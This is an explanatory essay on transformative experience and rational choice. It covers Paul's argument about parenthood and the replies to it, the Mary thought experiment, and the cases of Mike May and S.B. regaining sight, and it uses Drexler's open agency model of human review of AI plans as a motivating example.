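# Transformative experience and choosing futures whose value cannot be known in advance

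## What makes a future hard to judge in advance

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, and also changes what they most deeply want. Becoming a parent is the standard example, but emigrating, going to war and falling in love can also be transformative. Philosophers have argued since 2014 over whether anyone can rationally choose such an experience, when the person choosing cannot picture the result beforehand and will care about different things afterwards.

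The same difficulty can arise for a whole society. Suppose an AI system has drawn up a plan for a country's next fifty years, and a human reviewer can approve or reject it. Under the plan, people would have good health and a lot of free time. They would also come to perceive things that nobody perceives now and want things that hardly anybody wants now. Suppose the plan discloses all of this and correctly predicts that people would be content. Can the reviewer rationally rate that world before anyone has lived in it?

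### The open agency model

The reviewer's job comes from Eric Drexler's open agency model, a proposal for how people should use very capable AI. Drexler contrasts it with an older picture in which one powerful AI agent forms its own plans, perhaps secretly, and carries them out.

Drexler splits that work up. People give a goal to several generative models (systems, such as language models, that produce many different outputs from one request), which produce competing plans. People compare the plans with help from separate critics and drop most of them. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, with schedules and budgets. Independent monitors check the results, and the plan changes accordingly. Many people already plan holidays this way, choosing from itineraries a chatbot suggests before anything is booked. Drexler claims that the same approach scales to building a factory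 or developing a drug.

The split is between roles, and Drexler allows that arbitrarily capable models could in principle fill any of them. But in his later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among plans, and AI advisers look for problems and clarify trade-offs.

This depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement, because if the planner only proposes, a bad plan does most of its harm through someone's approval. Drexler regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection, which seems a sensible filter against concealed steps. It doesn't help when every step is clear but the result is still hard to value, because no description conveys what living in that future would be like. Similarly, the advisers can show that the plan trades solitude for company, but someone has to decide what each is worth.

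Drexler's other safeguard is to monitor the results and adjust the plan. This is a strong protection for most projects, but it is weaker here because the plan would already have begun to change the people judging the results halfway through.

### Expected utility, and why it needs a value for every outcome

Under the usual theory of rational choice, a person should pick the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a commuter can cycle to work or catch the bus on a day with a 30 per cent chance of rain. She values a dry ride at 10, a wet ride at −8, and the bus at 3 whatever the weather.

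Cycling: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 4.6

Bus: 3

So she should cycle. If the chance of rain were 50 per cent, cycling would come to only 1 and she should take the bus.

Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, breaks the procedure into steps: value each outcome of an option, estimate the probability of each, multiply and add, then repeat for the other options and choose the highest total. The later steps depend on the first. Suppose the commuter has never ridden in the rain and has no value for it. Cycling now totals 7 + 0.3*v*, where *v* is the missing value, and it beats the bus only if *v* is higher than about −13.3. She doesn't need to know *v* exactly, but without some idea of whether it is above or below −13.3, she can't tell which option has the higher total.

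Changing the decision rule doesn't remove the need for values. A cautious person might use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires no probabilities, but the commuter still has to know whether a wet ride is worse than the bus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes the general point that every decision procedure needs values and either probabilities or at least a list of possibilities.

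In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) accepts that ordinary people estimate, and that a decision based on quite rough values can be perfectly rational. But she claims that a person cannot determine the value of some outcomes with any accuracy at all, and her main example is having a first child. Much of the later dispute is about whether this claim is too strong, since a loose bound on the value is often enough to settle a choice.

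On another reading of the theory, the problem hardly comes up. Many economists use utilities to summarise the pattern in a person's choices, without claiming that they measure anything in the mind. Villiger explains that, on this reading, choosing to become a parent is rational as long as the person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, and nobody has to find a number by introspection. This position is respectable, but it offers little to a reviewer who has to deliberate about a plan and defend the verdict to other people, because consistency alone provides no grounds for the preference.

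### Judging in advance and judging afterwards

Judging in advance, or ex ante evaluation, means rating an option before anyone concerned has lived its outcome. The rating should be assessed by whether it was reasonable given what was known at the time. If the commuter cycles on a 30 per cent forecast of rain and gets soaked, she has had bad luck, but her decision was still a good one. Paul points out that a guess can also turn out to be right without having been reasonable. If a person assigned a value to an unknown experience and later found it was about right, that would not show the guess was reasonable, because she had nothing to base it on when she made it.

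An outcome is easier to judge afterwards if the person's tastes haven't changed, because she now knows what it is like. The commuter who comes home wet has the same tastes she left with, so she can correct her figure for next time. After a transformative experience, the person has also gained the missing information, but she may have acquired a new standard for weighing it. If she then judges the outcome favourably (later approval), it could be because the outcome was good all along or because it turned her into a person who likes it.

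### Mary and epistemic transformation

*What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986) gives the standard example of knowledge that only experience can supply. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all of physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including the science of colour vision, from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems plain that she learns what it is like to see red.

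Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. Mary already had every physical fact, so if she still had something to learn, the physical facts were not all the facts. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, replied that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it, so Mary gains a skill but no new fact. Paul sets this dispute aside, because the decision problem requires only that Mary gains something she did not have in the room.

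For someone reviewing an AI's plan, two of Jackson's clarifications matter more than the dispute over physicalism. He says that Mary's powers of imagination are irrelevant, because she might picture red correctly by chance and still not know what seeing it is like. He also says that the ignorance he cares about concerns *other people's* experiences. When Mary sees the tomato, she realises how little she had understood of everyone else's mental life. The reviewer is in much the same position with regard to those who would live under the plan.

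In Paul's version, Mary must decide whether to leave the room. Seeing red might delight or terrify her. Even if someone assured her that she would feel joy, she wouldn't know how intense it would be or what it is like to feel joy at that sight. So she can't assign a value to leaving.

To get this result, Paul drops one of Jackson's assumptions. Jackson's Mary has a complete science of the brain and might arguably work out which beliefs and desires seeing red will cause in her. Ordinary people can't do that. A good enough AI planner might come closer. It might forecast quite well how people would react to a new sense, but a reviewer reading the forecast would still not know what having that sense is like.

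Epistemic transformation is learning what an experience is like when the only way to learn is to have it. The experience has to be of a new *kind*, because every apple tastes slightly different and each one would otherwise count. *Transformative Experience* (Crockett, 2026) gives the example of tasting durian for the first time. People who have eaten the fruit report that it smells like dead rats, or that one either loves it or hates it, but someone who has only heard these reports still doesn't know how it tastes. Tasting durian is only an epistemic transformation, since the person's ambitions and friends stay the same.

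### Personal transformation

Personal transformation is a change in a person's core preferences, values or sense of self. Core preferences are those that many of a person's other wants and plans depend on, so ceasing to care about one's career may well be a personal transformation, unlike switching from tea to coffee.

Personal transformation may not require a new kind of experience. In *Familiar transformative experiences*, Randell (2023) describes Patrick, who has lived alone before and does so again after a long relationship ends. He already knows what living alone is like, but this time he comes to prize his independence, and that change affects the rest of his life. On Paul's definition, this is only personal transformation, because the kind of experience is familiar to him. Randell resists that description because she thinks Patrick does learn something, since his changed perspective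 reveals features of living alone that he had not appreciated before. That seems right about Patrick, but it broadens the definition considerably, and Paul's narrower version is more useful for distinguishing the two kinds of change.

The cases that trouble philosophers most both teach a person what a new experience is like and change what she cares about. According to Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, the first change produces the second. Once a person knows what the experience is like, she can imagine and compare situations that she couldn't before, and what she discovers by doing so changes what she cares about. Crockett notes that cognitive scientists have yet to establish whether the changes always happen in that order, and whether they are usually sudden or gradual.

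Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* named the problem. Villiger considers it the first work to connect the two kinds of change in depth and to suggest that they create a distinct decision puzzle. Lewis had already argued that no description can replace certain experiences, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit had suggested in *Big Decisions* (2006) that ordinary decision theory fits middle-sized choices but may fail for very big ones.

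### Three gaps

At least three separate gaps make a future hard to judge in advance. They are easy to lump together as uncertainty, but they call for different remedies.

One difficulty is **not knowing what an outcome is like**. Someone in Mary's position can't give the outcome the value that the calculation needs. Paul's argument about parenthood starts from this problem. If anything can supply the value, it will be evidence, either testimony from people who have had the experience or a resemblance to something familiar.

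Another difficulty is **not knowing what one will want**. A person may know what broken nights are like but not how much she will mind them when the crying baby is her own. She makes the decision using her present values, which may have changed by the time the outcome arrives. Evidence could help here too, such as data on how the preferences of people like her have shifted.

Unlike the other gaps, the remaining one, **not knowing whose wants should count**, can persist even when all the facts are known. Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had foreseen, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the case with questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" To use invented figures, he might rate childless life at 6 and fatherhood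 at 3 beforehand, then rate them at 4 and 8 afterwards. His choice was wrong by the earlier ratings but right by the later ones, and no further information about fatherhood will settle which ratings should count.

Some philosophers see a more fundamental problem, which is that the person who chooses a future may not exist by the time it arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and expects that wealth will one day make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. If he is right that losing his ideals would end his existence, his self-interest today gives him no reason to care how content the rich man will be.

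The man who feared becoming boring had to consider only his own preferences, before and after the change. Someone reviewing a proposed world has to consider their own preferences, those of everyone alive now, and those the inhabitants would have once the plan had changed them. Nobody will hold that last set of preferences unless the reviewer approves the plan.

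## Becoming a parent and the limits of expected value

A couple deciding whether to have a first child face a smaller version of the reviewer's problem. They have to judge the value of a life neither has lived, and having the child may change what they want from it. Unlike the reviewer, they can ask parents what it is like. Much of the dispute about parenthood is over how much someone without children can learn from the answers.

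### The missing value

Paul begins with how modern culture tells couples to decide whether to have a child. Childless couples with the health and money to raise a child are meant to think about what having one of their own would be like, compare that with staying childless, and choose the life they expect to be better. Parenting guides encourage this by telling readers to picture themselves in five and ten years and to ask whether a baby would improve an already happy life. Some programmes give teenagers a doll that wakes up three times a night, to convince them that they aren't ready.

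The couple are comparing subjective values. An outcome's subjective value is the value it has for a person because of what it is like to live it. Subjective value includes more than pleasure and pain, because the beliefs, emotions and desires that come with a life are part of what it is like to live it.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reconstruct Paul's argument as a series of premises. Fitted to parenthood, it runs roughly as follows:

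1. Having a first child is an epistemic transformation, so a childless person does not know what it would be like for her.
2. If she does not know what it would be like, she cannot rationally judge its subjective value.
3. If she cannot judge that value, she cannot rationally choose by comparing the subjective values of the two lives.
4. So she cannot rationally choose in the way the guides recommend.

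Paul's case for the opening premise is partly biological. Pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding change a mother's hormones, and new fathers' hormones change too. Changing a nephew's nappy doesn't produce that response. Babysitting teaches a person how to hold a baby and give it a bottle, but Paul thinks having one's own child differs in kind. She also compares parenthood to tasting Vegemite, the Australian spread, which Lewis had used as an example of a taste nobody can learn from a description. She argues that it would be odd to accept this about a spread and deny it about bearing and raising a child.

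Some childless people may know more about parenthood than Paul's premise allows. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, restates Paul's argument from the position of a woman whom society urges to imagine motherhood before choosing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman objects that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that someone with enough of that experience may already have been transformed. That reply preserves the premise, but it means the argument applies to only some childless people.

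A woman who doesn't know what having her child will be like also doesn't know whether she will feel elation or, like many new parents, depression. She can't tell whether she will care less about her career or love her cat as much as before. According to Paul, listing the possibilities doesn't help. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can list "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting" as outcomes, but she doesn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be, and the expected value calculation depends on that.

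Paul argues against the couple leaving the unknown value out and deciding on everything else, because that value might swamp the rest. A man who wants to pass on his genes can count that in favour of having a child, but the experience of raising one might be so good or so bad that his genes hardly matter. When the stakes are low, a known value can instead swamp the unknown one. If Australia paid tourists a large sum to try Vegemite, they could sensibly take the money whatever it tasted like. Philosophers disagree about how widely Paul's argument applies. Villiger defends it, but he also reports Antti Kauppinen's view that subjective value is irrelevant to choices like having a child, which people should base on something objectively valuable that fits their past efforts and commitments.

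### What the argument rules out

Paul concludes only that a choice based on imagining what parenthood will be like is not rational, whether the choice is to have a child or not. Someone who stays childless because she is sure she would hate losing her weekends is choosing no more rationally than someone who has a baby because she is sure she would love being a parent. The argument also applies to people who cannot conceive and who grieve for the experience they imagine they would have had. Paul says their grief is not rational, but that this doesn't make it wrong or blameworthy.

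Her stated conclusion is about the method of choosing, not that every choice to have a child is irrational, though she remarks at one point that ordinary rationality "arguably" permits neither option. Her argument does not apply to reasons people used to have for becoming parents, such as needing an heir or more hands on the farm, and it leaves room for moral reasons. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) reads her book in the same way: transformative choices cannot be rational *if* one accepts what she calls the cultural paradigm for making them.

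Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, points out that Paul's argument also concerns only deliberation. Suppose a man takes an umbrella because he always dresses as much like Mary Poppins as he can, and taking it happens to have the highest expected utility. He has done nothing wrong according to a theory that only evaluates choices, but he has if the theory also governs how people reach them, because the chance of rain played no part in his thinking. Paul needs a theory that governs how people reach their choices. A couple who can't work out the value of parenthood might still pick the option with the higher expected utility, but they would have no better grounds for picking it than the man had for taking the umbrella.

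### Treating the unknown value as one more uncertainty

The main reply to Paul accepts that the prospective parent doesn't know how much she would value parenthood, but denies that she needs to. Expected utility theory is designed to handle uncertainty. A commuter who doesn't know whether it will rain can assign a probability to each possibility, and a prospective parent can likewise assign probabilities to the different values parenthood might have for her. Pettigrew calls this the fine-graining response, because it divides the outcome "I become a parent" into several outcomes with different values. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, he had already proposed reformulating decision theory to meet Paul's challenge.

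Suppose a woman rates a childless life at 60. She thinks parenthood might be worth 100, 70 or 10 to her, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Parenthood: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 73

Childless life: 60

She should have the child. Now suppose that she is less hopeful and makes the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

Parenthood: 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 55

Now she should not. If she keeps the middle probability at 0.3, the choice flips when the chance of the best outcome falls below about 36 per cent. She has used only how much she might value each of these lives and how likely each value is, with no information about what any of them feels like.

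The method takes account of how strongly people feel as well as how many feel that way. In Pettigrew's illustration, 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent value it at 3, and 30 per cent value it at −12. The expected utility of becoming a parent is then 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, a person who uses those proportions as their own probabilities should stay childless, even though 70 per cent of parents are glad to be parents.

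Paul answers in a footnote that, for parenthood, people cannot restrict the range of possible values and their probabilities in any reasonable way. If she is right, the method fails, because one extreme value can overturn the result. Suppose a quarter of the probability of the hopeful woman's worst case belongs instead to a catastrophe she hadn't listed, worth −300. The probabilities are now 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and her total drops from 73 to 57.5, which reverses her choice.

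Many prospective parents probably leave out something like that. But the claim that they have no reasonable way to limit the range seems too strong. An enormous number of people have become parents, and what they say and do afterwards puts at least loose bounds on how good and how bad parenthood tends to be. According to Pettigrew, Paul allows that a person can list the possible values and assign probabilities to them. Her main worry is the evidence for those probabilities.

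### The mystery box

Dougherty and colleagues object that people can judge an experience's value without knowing what it is like. In their main example, a fairground has a "Mystery Closet" (often retold as a mystery box) in which customers undergo an experience that almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Someone outside doesn't know what the experience is like, but she can be confident that it is good, and it would be rational for her to go in.

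The example works because an experience's character and its value differ. Two people can taste the same sugar and like it to different degrees. So a person can have evidence about an experience's value without knowing its character, and bad experiences show this even more clearly than good ones. Most people don't know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but they are right to expect it to be awful. Someone who has never been tortured can also rationally refuse to undergo torture for a couple of dollars.

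Besides testimony, observation can provide such evidence. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog on a beach, chasing a tennis ball and wagging its tail. People can see that the dog is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Similar experiences also provide evidence. Someone who hates soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies has a reason to expect to dislike Vegemite, and a kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some reason to expect to like being a parent, however poorly he can imagine it.

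Paul has conceded much of this. She says that if a perfect duplicate of a person had a child and reported back, the duplicate probably couldn't teach that person what having a child is like. But if the duplicate told the person what values to assign, she says, the person could use decision theory. That separates the value of the experience from its character, as the closet does, and leaves only the question of how good real testimony is compared with a duplicate's. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) says outright that expert advice solves the problem of the missing value, because it supplies information about values that people can't get for themselves.

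Paul's original argument would also rule out rational choice in almost every case, because almost any decision might lead to some new experience. If Mary leaves her black-and-white room and someone asks her on a date, there is a small chance that saying yes will one day make her a parent. If the argument is right, she can't value that outcome, so she can't rationally decide about the date. Dougherty and colleagues treat this as a reason to examine the premises more closely, and they note that Paul later narrowed her concern to high-stakes choices, where testimony conflicts and core preferences change.

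Parents do disagree, which makes parenthood a much harder case than the closet. Dougherty and colleagues admit this and illustrate the difficulty with an example of conflicting testimony. Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting. A pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her guards say it's no big deal either way. She can't tell from this how large the minority is, or how much better a king of fruits is than a delicacy. They compare her position with a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and an onlooker must decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. The onlooker has some evidence, but no obvious way to turn it into a number. Some philosophers respond by using a range of probabilities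 instead of a single one.

Evidence can be sparse and messy even when choosing toothpaste, which involves no new experience, so Dougherty and colleagues conclude that parenthood shares an old problem. That seems right about the logic of Paul's argument, but a familiar problem can still be serious. It is more serious for someone reviewing a proposed world, because nobody has lived in that world yet.

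### What parents report

Paul also considers using statistics to make the decision. She sorts people by comparing the life they have with the life they would otherwise have had. Lucky parents are better off than they would have been without children, and unlucky parents are worse off. Childless people divide in the same way. If most parents were lucky and most childless people were unlucky, a couple could ignore their feelings and choose to have a child because the odds favored it.

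The evidence she cites does not support that bet. It dates from 1989 to 2013, so it is more useful as history than as guidance for a couple deciding now. Survey analyses by the sociologist Robin Simon, published in 2005 (with Ranae Evenson) and 2008, found no group of parents, by income, marital status, gender, race or education, with higher emotional well-being than non-parents. People who had never had children were about as satisfied as parents whose children had left home. Psychologists' results were more mixed. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues reported lower well-being among parents in 2004, while Katherine Nelson and colleagues reported in 2013 that fathers, but not mothers, were more satisfied with their lives than their childless peers. Parents also seemed to have higher highs and lower lows than non-parents.

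None of these comparisons measures luck in Paul's sense. A survey can record how satisfied a parent is, but not how satisfied the same person would have been without the child. People who expect to enjoy raising children are also presumably more likely to have them, so the average for parents partly reflects people who had good reason to expect satisfaction. A woman who is hesitating may end up less satisfied than that average. The childless group includes both people who never wanted children and people who badly wanted them but couldn't have them. If the latter lower the group's average satisfaction, parenthood will look better than it would be for someone who is free to choose.

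Asking parents whether they regret having children gets closer to Paul's groups, because it prompts each parent to compare two lives. But admitting regret can sound like wishing one's child away. Anonymity reduces embarrassment, but it doesn't help when a parent won't admit the regret to herself. A father may also think that his life has become harder and narrower and still honestly say he has no regret, because he loves his child and can't want that particular child not to exist. Regret surveys therefore probably understate how many parents are worse off by the standards they had before having children.

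The hopeful woman's choice would stay the same even if a fair number of parents hid how little they valued parenthood. Suppose she took her probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from a survey, and some of the parents who claimed a value of 100 really valued parenthood at 10. About 15 in every 100 parents would have to be hiding this before her total fell below 60. For someone whose total was only 62, three in every 100 would be enough to reverse the choice.

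### Which parents count as similar

The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection to survey figures. She holds that a belief about a probability, like any other belief, may or may not be knowledge. Suppose one person knows that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Another gives the same figure because they heard it from an expert, who in this case made it up. Both have the right number, but only the first person has knowledge.

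Moss argues that statistics about a group often don't give a person knowledge of their own chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with childbirth. Suppose that half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50 per cent, because she can't rule out belonging to the second group. Moss calls that group an alternative reference class, and a prospective parent belongs to many of them. As Pettigrew explains it, Moss adds that people should base decisions on probabilities only if they know them, and that high stakes make more reference classes relevant. On this view, survey figures can guide a choice between Vegemite and Marmite but not the higher-stakes choice of whether to have a child.

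Suppose the probabilities that gave the earlier figure of 73 describe parents in general, and those that gave 55 describe parents with no family nearby. A woman whose family lives abroad then can't simply use 73.

Pettigrew agrees that she can't. He thinks her probabilities would be unjustified as well as unknown, so Moss's special notion of knowledge isn't needed to explain the mistake. But he thinks she can act without first ruling out the other group, by building her uncertainty about it into her estimate. He gives the example of a moderately anxious man who enjoys the company of his nieces and nephew. The man has reason to think that anxiety affects how people value parenthood and that fondness for children makes little difference. He doesn't know how anxious parents in particular rate it, so he weights each possibility by how likely he finds it and combines the result with the figures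 for all parents.

The woman with no family nearby can do something similar without being sure which group she belongs to. If *p* is her probability that the general figures fit her, then the expected value of parenthood is 73*p* + 55(1 − *p*), which is more than 60 as long as *p* is above about 0.28.

Moss could reply that her blended figure is justified but still isn't knowledge, because she may have overlooked some trait that matters. Pettigrew answers that this standard would rule out too much. When the stakes are high, hardly anyone could know that the chance of rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50 per cent, because hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain. The same goes for a doctor treating a serious illness with a drug that cured 98 per cent of patients in trials. The doctor needs some guide, and the trial figure is a sensible place to start.

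Pettigrew has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his method requires evidence about which traits matter, and Paul doubts that people have that evidence. When discouraging surveys come out, parents tell themselves they always knew they would be the exception, which she regards as rationalisation. She allows that future research might uncover the relevant traits (as might AI systems trained on a person's own history), but suspects better data will help only to a limited extent.

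### Whose decision is it?

Even perfect statistics would not satisfy Paul. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless because the data indicate she will be better off. Anne has always thought a child would make her miserable but has one because the data indicate she will be better off as a parent. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. Lisa doesn't want a child, and the data support staying childless, but Paul says she just got lucky, since what she wanted played no part in her reasoning.

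In her 2014 book, Paul argued that people who hand such choices over to other people's reports act inauthentically, because they no longer own the decision and are alienated from it: "We would face a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Villiger spells out how demanding this view is. Even someone who miraculously knew the exact subjective value of parenthood would not, on Paul's view, choose authentically unless she had worked it out by imagining the life for herself, so better evidence can't meet the objection.

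Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne bizarre. She used to believe that parenthood would be bad for her, and she changed her mind after learning what happened to other people. They suggest that Paul conflates two senses of deciding "first-personally", which are deciding by imagining the experience from the inside and deciding with the aim of satisfying one's own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, and testimony is a good way to find out how to satisfy those desires. For example, someone who enters the Mystery Closet because everyone enjoyed it is still trying to satisfy her own desires.

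Pettigrew makes a similar distinction. A woman who consults other parents learns about her own utilities, as long as those parents resemble her, whereas a man who settles a moral question by following the majority doesn't learn what he himself thinks is right. Sally's longing for children can also count as evidence. If people who have always wanted children tend to be happier with them, her longing should inform her choice of reference class. Paul's description of Sally leaves out this possibility, and much of the strangeness comes from that omission.

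Some evidence suggests that ordinary people share Paul's feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2022 study by Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo, who gave people stories in which careful deliberation pointed one way and intuition the other. In one story, the choice was between a romantic partner who was the better match on paper and one with whom the chooser felt a stronger connection. People leaned strongly towards the felt connection, and they favoured intuition more when they thought a choice involved authenticity. These results don't show, however, that choosing by testimony is inauthentic.

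Paul's later version of the worry is more persuasive. She grants that experts can supply the missing value, but says that knowing what a life is like still helps a person understand why its sacrifices are worth making. A woman who has a child may lose income and promotions, and "people like you were glad" does little to explain why she accepted that. Paul also says that the choice is about which kind of person to be, and that the testimony comes from people whom parenthood has already changed. So someone who would be happier as a parent can reasonably refuse because she prefers to keep caring about what she cares about now, and nobody is entitled to tell her that she has failed to see what is good for her. The objection now concerns whose wants should count, rather than ignorance of what parenthood is like, and survey data can't settle that question.

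### Choosing for or against revelation

Paul suggests that a person who can't value parenthood by what it will be like may still be able to choose by whether she wants to find out. She argues that discovering what an experience is like has a value of its own, which she calls revelation, whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. She writes of having a child that "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become" (2014, quoted in McQueen, 2017, *Choosing to be changed*). Someone who would rather keep her present life and preferences can rationally choose not to have a child on the same basis.

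As Pettigrew explains, Paul leaves decision theory as it is and changes its inputs. The utilities now measure only how much a person values discovering what a new experience is like. McQueen's example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering working in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't value that life in advance, but if she values discovering it at 20 and keeping her present life at 15, she should go.

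The idea of revelation doesn't help Julia choose between two unfamiliar options, such as going to Syria and joining a monastery, because both would be discoveries. Villiger lists this among the standard objections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports a sharper version from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who objects that revelation for its own sake provides no way to value different revelations differently. Paul replied in 2019 that a person choosing between two transformations must choose to discover one kind of life over another. That describes the choice accurately but doesn't help Julia make it. If she prefers Syria because she expects the work to be worthwhile, she is ranking the options by that expectation rather than by revelation, and if she has no such reason, her choice is arbitrary.

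Valuing revelation can also justify choosing something terrible. A year of solitary confinement would teach Julia what an extreme life is like and might well change her. If discovery counts for 20 whether the experience is good or bad, confinement also beats staying at home. Paul could exclude it by saying that everyone knows solitary confinement is awful. But people who haven't been through it know this from testimony and observation, and if Julia can use those to rule out confinement, she can also use them to estimate the value of other lives. The remaining difference is that reports about parenthood are more mixed, which the calculation with several possible values was designed to handle.

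Villiger describes two further problems. Paul rejected ordinary reasons for having a child because the unknown experience might outweigh them, but it could outweigh the value of discovery just as easily. It is also unclear what kind of value revelation has. If its value comes from how the discovery feels, a person can't know it beforehand. If it doesn't, it is one more non-subjective value, and Paul has said that such values can't settle the matter alone. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, questions whether discovery has a feel of its own. He says that people who try durian want to know how it tastes, and hardly any of them care how it feels to *know* this. He doubts that the knowing feels like anything.

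Bykvist thinks revelation is a good reason to try durian, which satisfies curiosity at little risk. Larger choices put other things at stake, including the chooser's career and the child who will exist as a result. Someone who said they had joined a war or had a baby to find out how it felt would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed.

McQueen is more sympathetic, and he separates two readings of the proposal. He rejects the strong reading, on which revelation is the only rational basis for a transformative choice. On the weak reading, which he attributes to Paul, a person should consult revelation if she wants to take future experience into account, but it competes with her other reasons. He thinks it should often carry little weight even then. A person's existing values, roles and commitments can give her reasons to act however the experience turns out. Julia, for example, might go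 to Syria because she is a doctor and people there need one. Another advantage of such reasons is that she can offer them to the people her choice affects, such as the family she leaves behind.

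## Gaining sight as an adult and the limits of imagination

Someone who has been blind since infancy and is offered surgery to give them sight has much less to go on than a couple considering having a baby, who can at least spend time with other people's children. People who gain or regain sight late in life are the closest real counterparts to Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. But Mary's eyes and brain work normally when she leaves the room, so she sees the tomato as anyone else would. A person who has been blind for decades may still not see as other people do, even with a working eye.

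### Mike May

Mike May was three and a half when a chemical explosion destroyed his left eye and badly damaged the cornea of his right. For the next 43 years he could perceive some light but no shapes, and he reported no visual memories. According to *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015), he broke several downhill skiing records during those years, worked for the CIA and invented a GPS system for blind people. He skied by following a guide's spoken directions.

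In 2000, a corneal transplant and stem cell therapy gave May sight in his right eye. Fine, Wade and colleagues began testing him five months later and reported the results in *Long-term deprivation affects visual perception and cortex* (2003), which May coauthored. The eye focused well and the retina looked healthy, but the finest stripes he could see were more than twenty times coarser than the finest that normally sighted people can see. The researchers concluded that the loss was in his brain.

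Some parts of vision came easily. He saw colours and simple shapes, judged the direction of movement well, and within a year could catch a large, bright ball about 80 per cent of the time. But he could name only 25 per cent of common objects. He told men's faces from women's 70 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50, and relied on single features such as hair length. He described a line drawing of a cube as "a square with lines", yet he saw a cube immediately once the drawing moved as a solid object would. He beat the sighted volunteers on one test because he wasn't fooled by a perspective illusion that makes two identical table tops look different.

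Skiing got harder at first. He shut his eyes on the slopes because what he saw made him afraid that he was about to hit something. After two years he could work out the shape of a slope from its shadows, and he kept his eyes open on all but the most difficult runs. He said he was still guessing what he was looking at, but had become better at it.

More practice changed little. Huber, Webster and colleagues (2015) retested May in 2013, using new pictures because he had studied the old ones, and reported the results in *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity*. He had not improved significantly at recognising objects or faces, and his judgements of faces were now statistically indistinguishable from guesses. May told them he no longer challenged his vision much. He used it where motion or colour gave him a clue, and relied on touch and hearing to read or recognise people.

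May's case complicates the lesson usually drawn from Mary. If his sighted friends had somehow conveyed exactly what seeing is like for them before his operation, he would have learned what it is like to recognise a friend across a room at a glance, which the operation never enabled him to do. He needed reports from people who had gained sight late, and Fine and colleagues could cite only a handful. That small group was his only reference class, whereas prospective parents have too many to choose from.

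The test scores don't show whether the operation was worth it to him, either. Macmillan's textbook page *Learning to See* mentions in a caption that he marvels at dust floating in sunlight, a benefit that nobody considering the surgery would have thought to list.

### S.B.

Corneal grafts may well have made life worse for a patient known as S.B. He had lost his sight at ten months and was 52 when he had the operations, in December 1958 and January 1959. Before them, he could still make out light and vague hand movements, and he remembered red, white and black. Gregory and Wallace (1963), in *Recovery from Early Blindness*, first examined him 48 days after the first graft.

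When the bandages came off, S.B. heard the surgeon's voice, turned towards it and saw a blur. He worked out that the blur must be a face, because voices come from faces. By the time Gregory and Wallace met him, he could name almost anything in the room, and he surprised them by reading the time from a wall clock. He then showed them a watch with no glass, which he had read by touch for years. His school had also taught him capital letters by touch, but not small letters, and he could now read only the capitals by sight.

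He made odd mistakes about things he had never handled. He thought he could safely lower himself to the ground by his hands from a window 30 or 40 feet up. Buses looked the right length but too tall, probably because he had walked along them without feeling how high they were. He had expected a quarter moon to look like a quarter of a cake. The reference entry *Blindness, recovery from* describes a later visit to the Science Museum, where he could say almost nothing about a lathe until he had run his hands over it with his eyes shut. He then opened his eyes and said, "Now that I've felt it I can see."

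S.B. had told his surgeon that he had an accurate mental picture of anything he could touch, and he seems to have been largely right about shapes. He was much less prepared for how sight would change his life. Six months after the operation he was dispirited, found the world drab and sometimes didn't bother to put the light on at night. As a blind man he had been proud of his gardening, his long cycle rides with a hand on a friend's shoulder, and the stove he had installed in his shed. Now these achievements seemed paltry to him, and his workmates teased him because he couldn't read. Gregory and Wallace felt that he had "lost more than he had gained". He died in August 1960.

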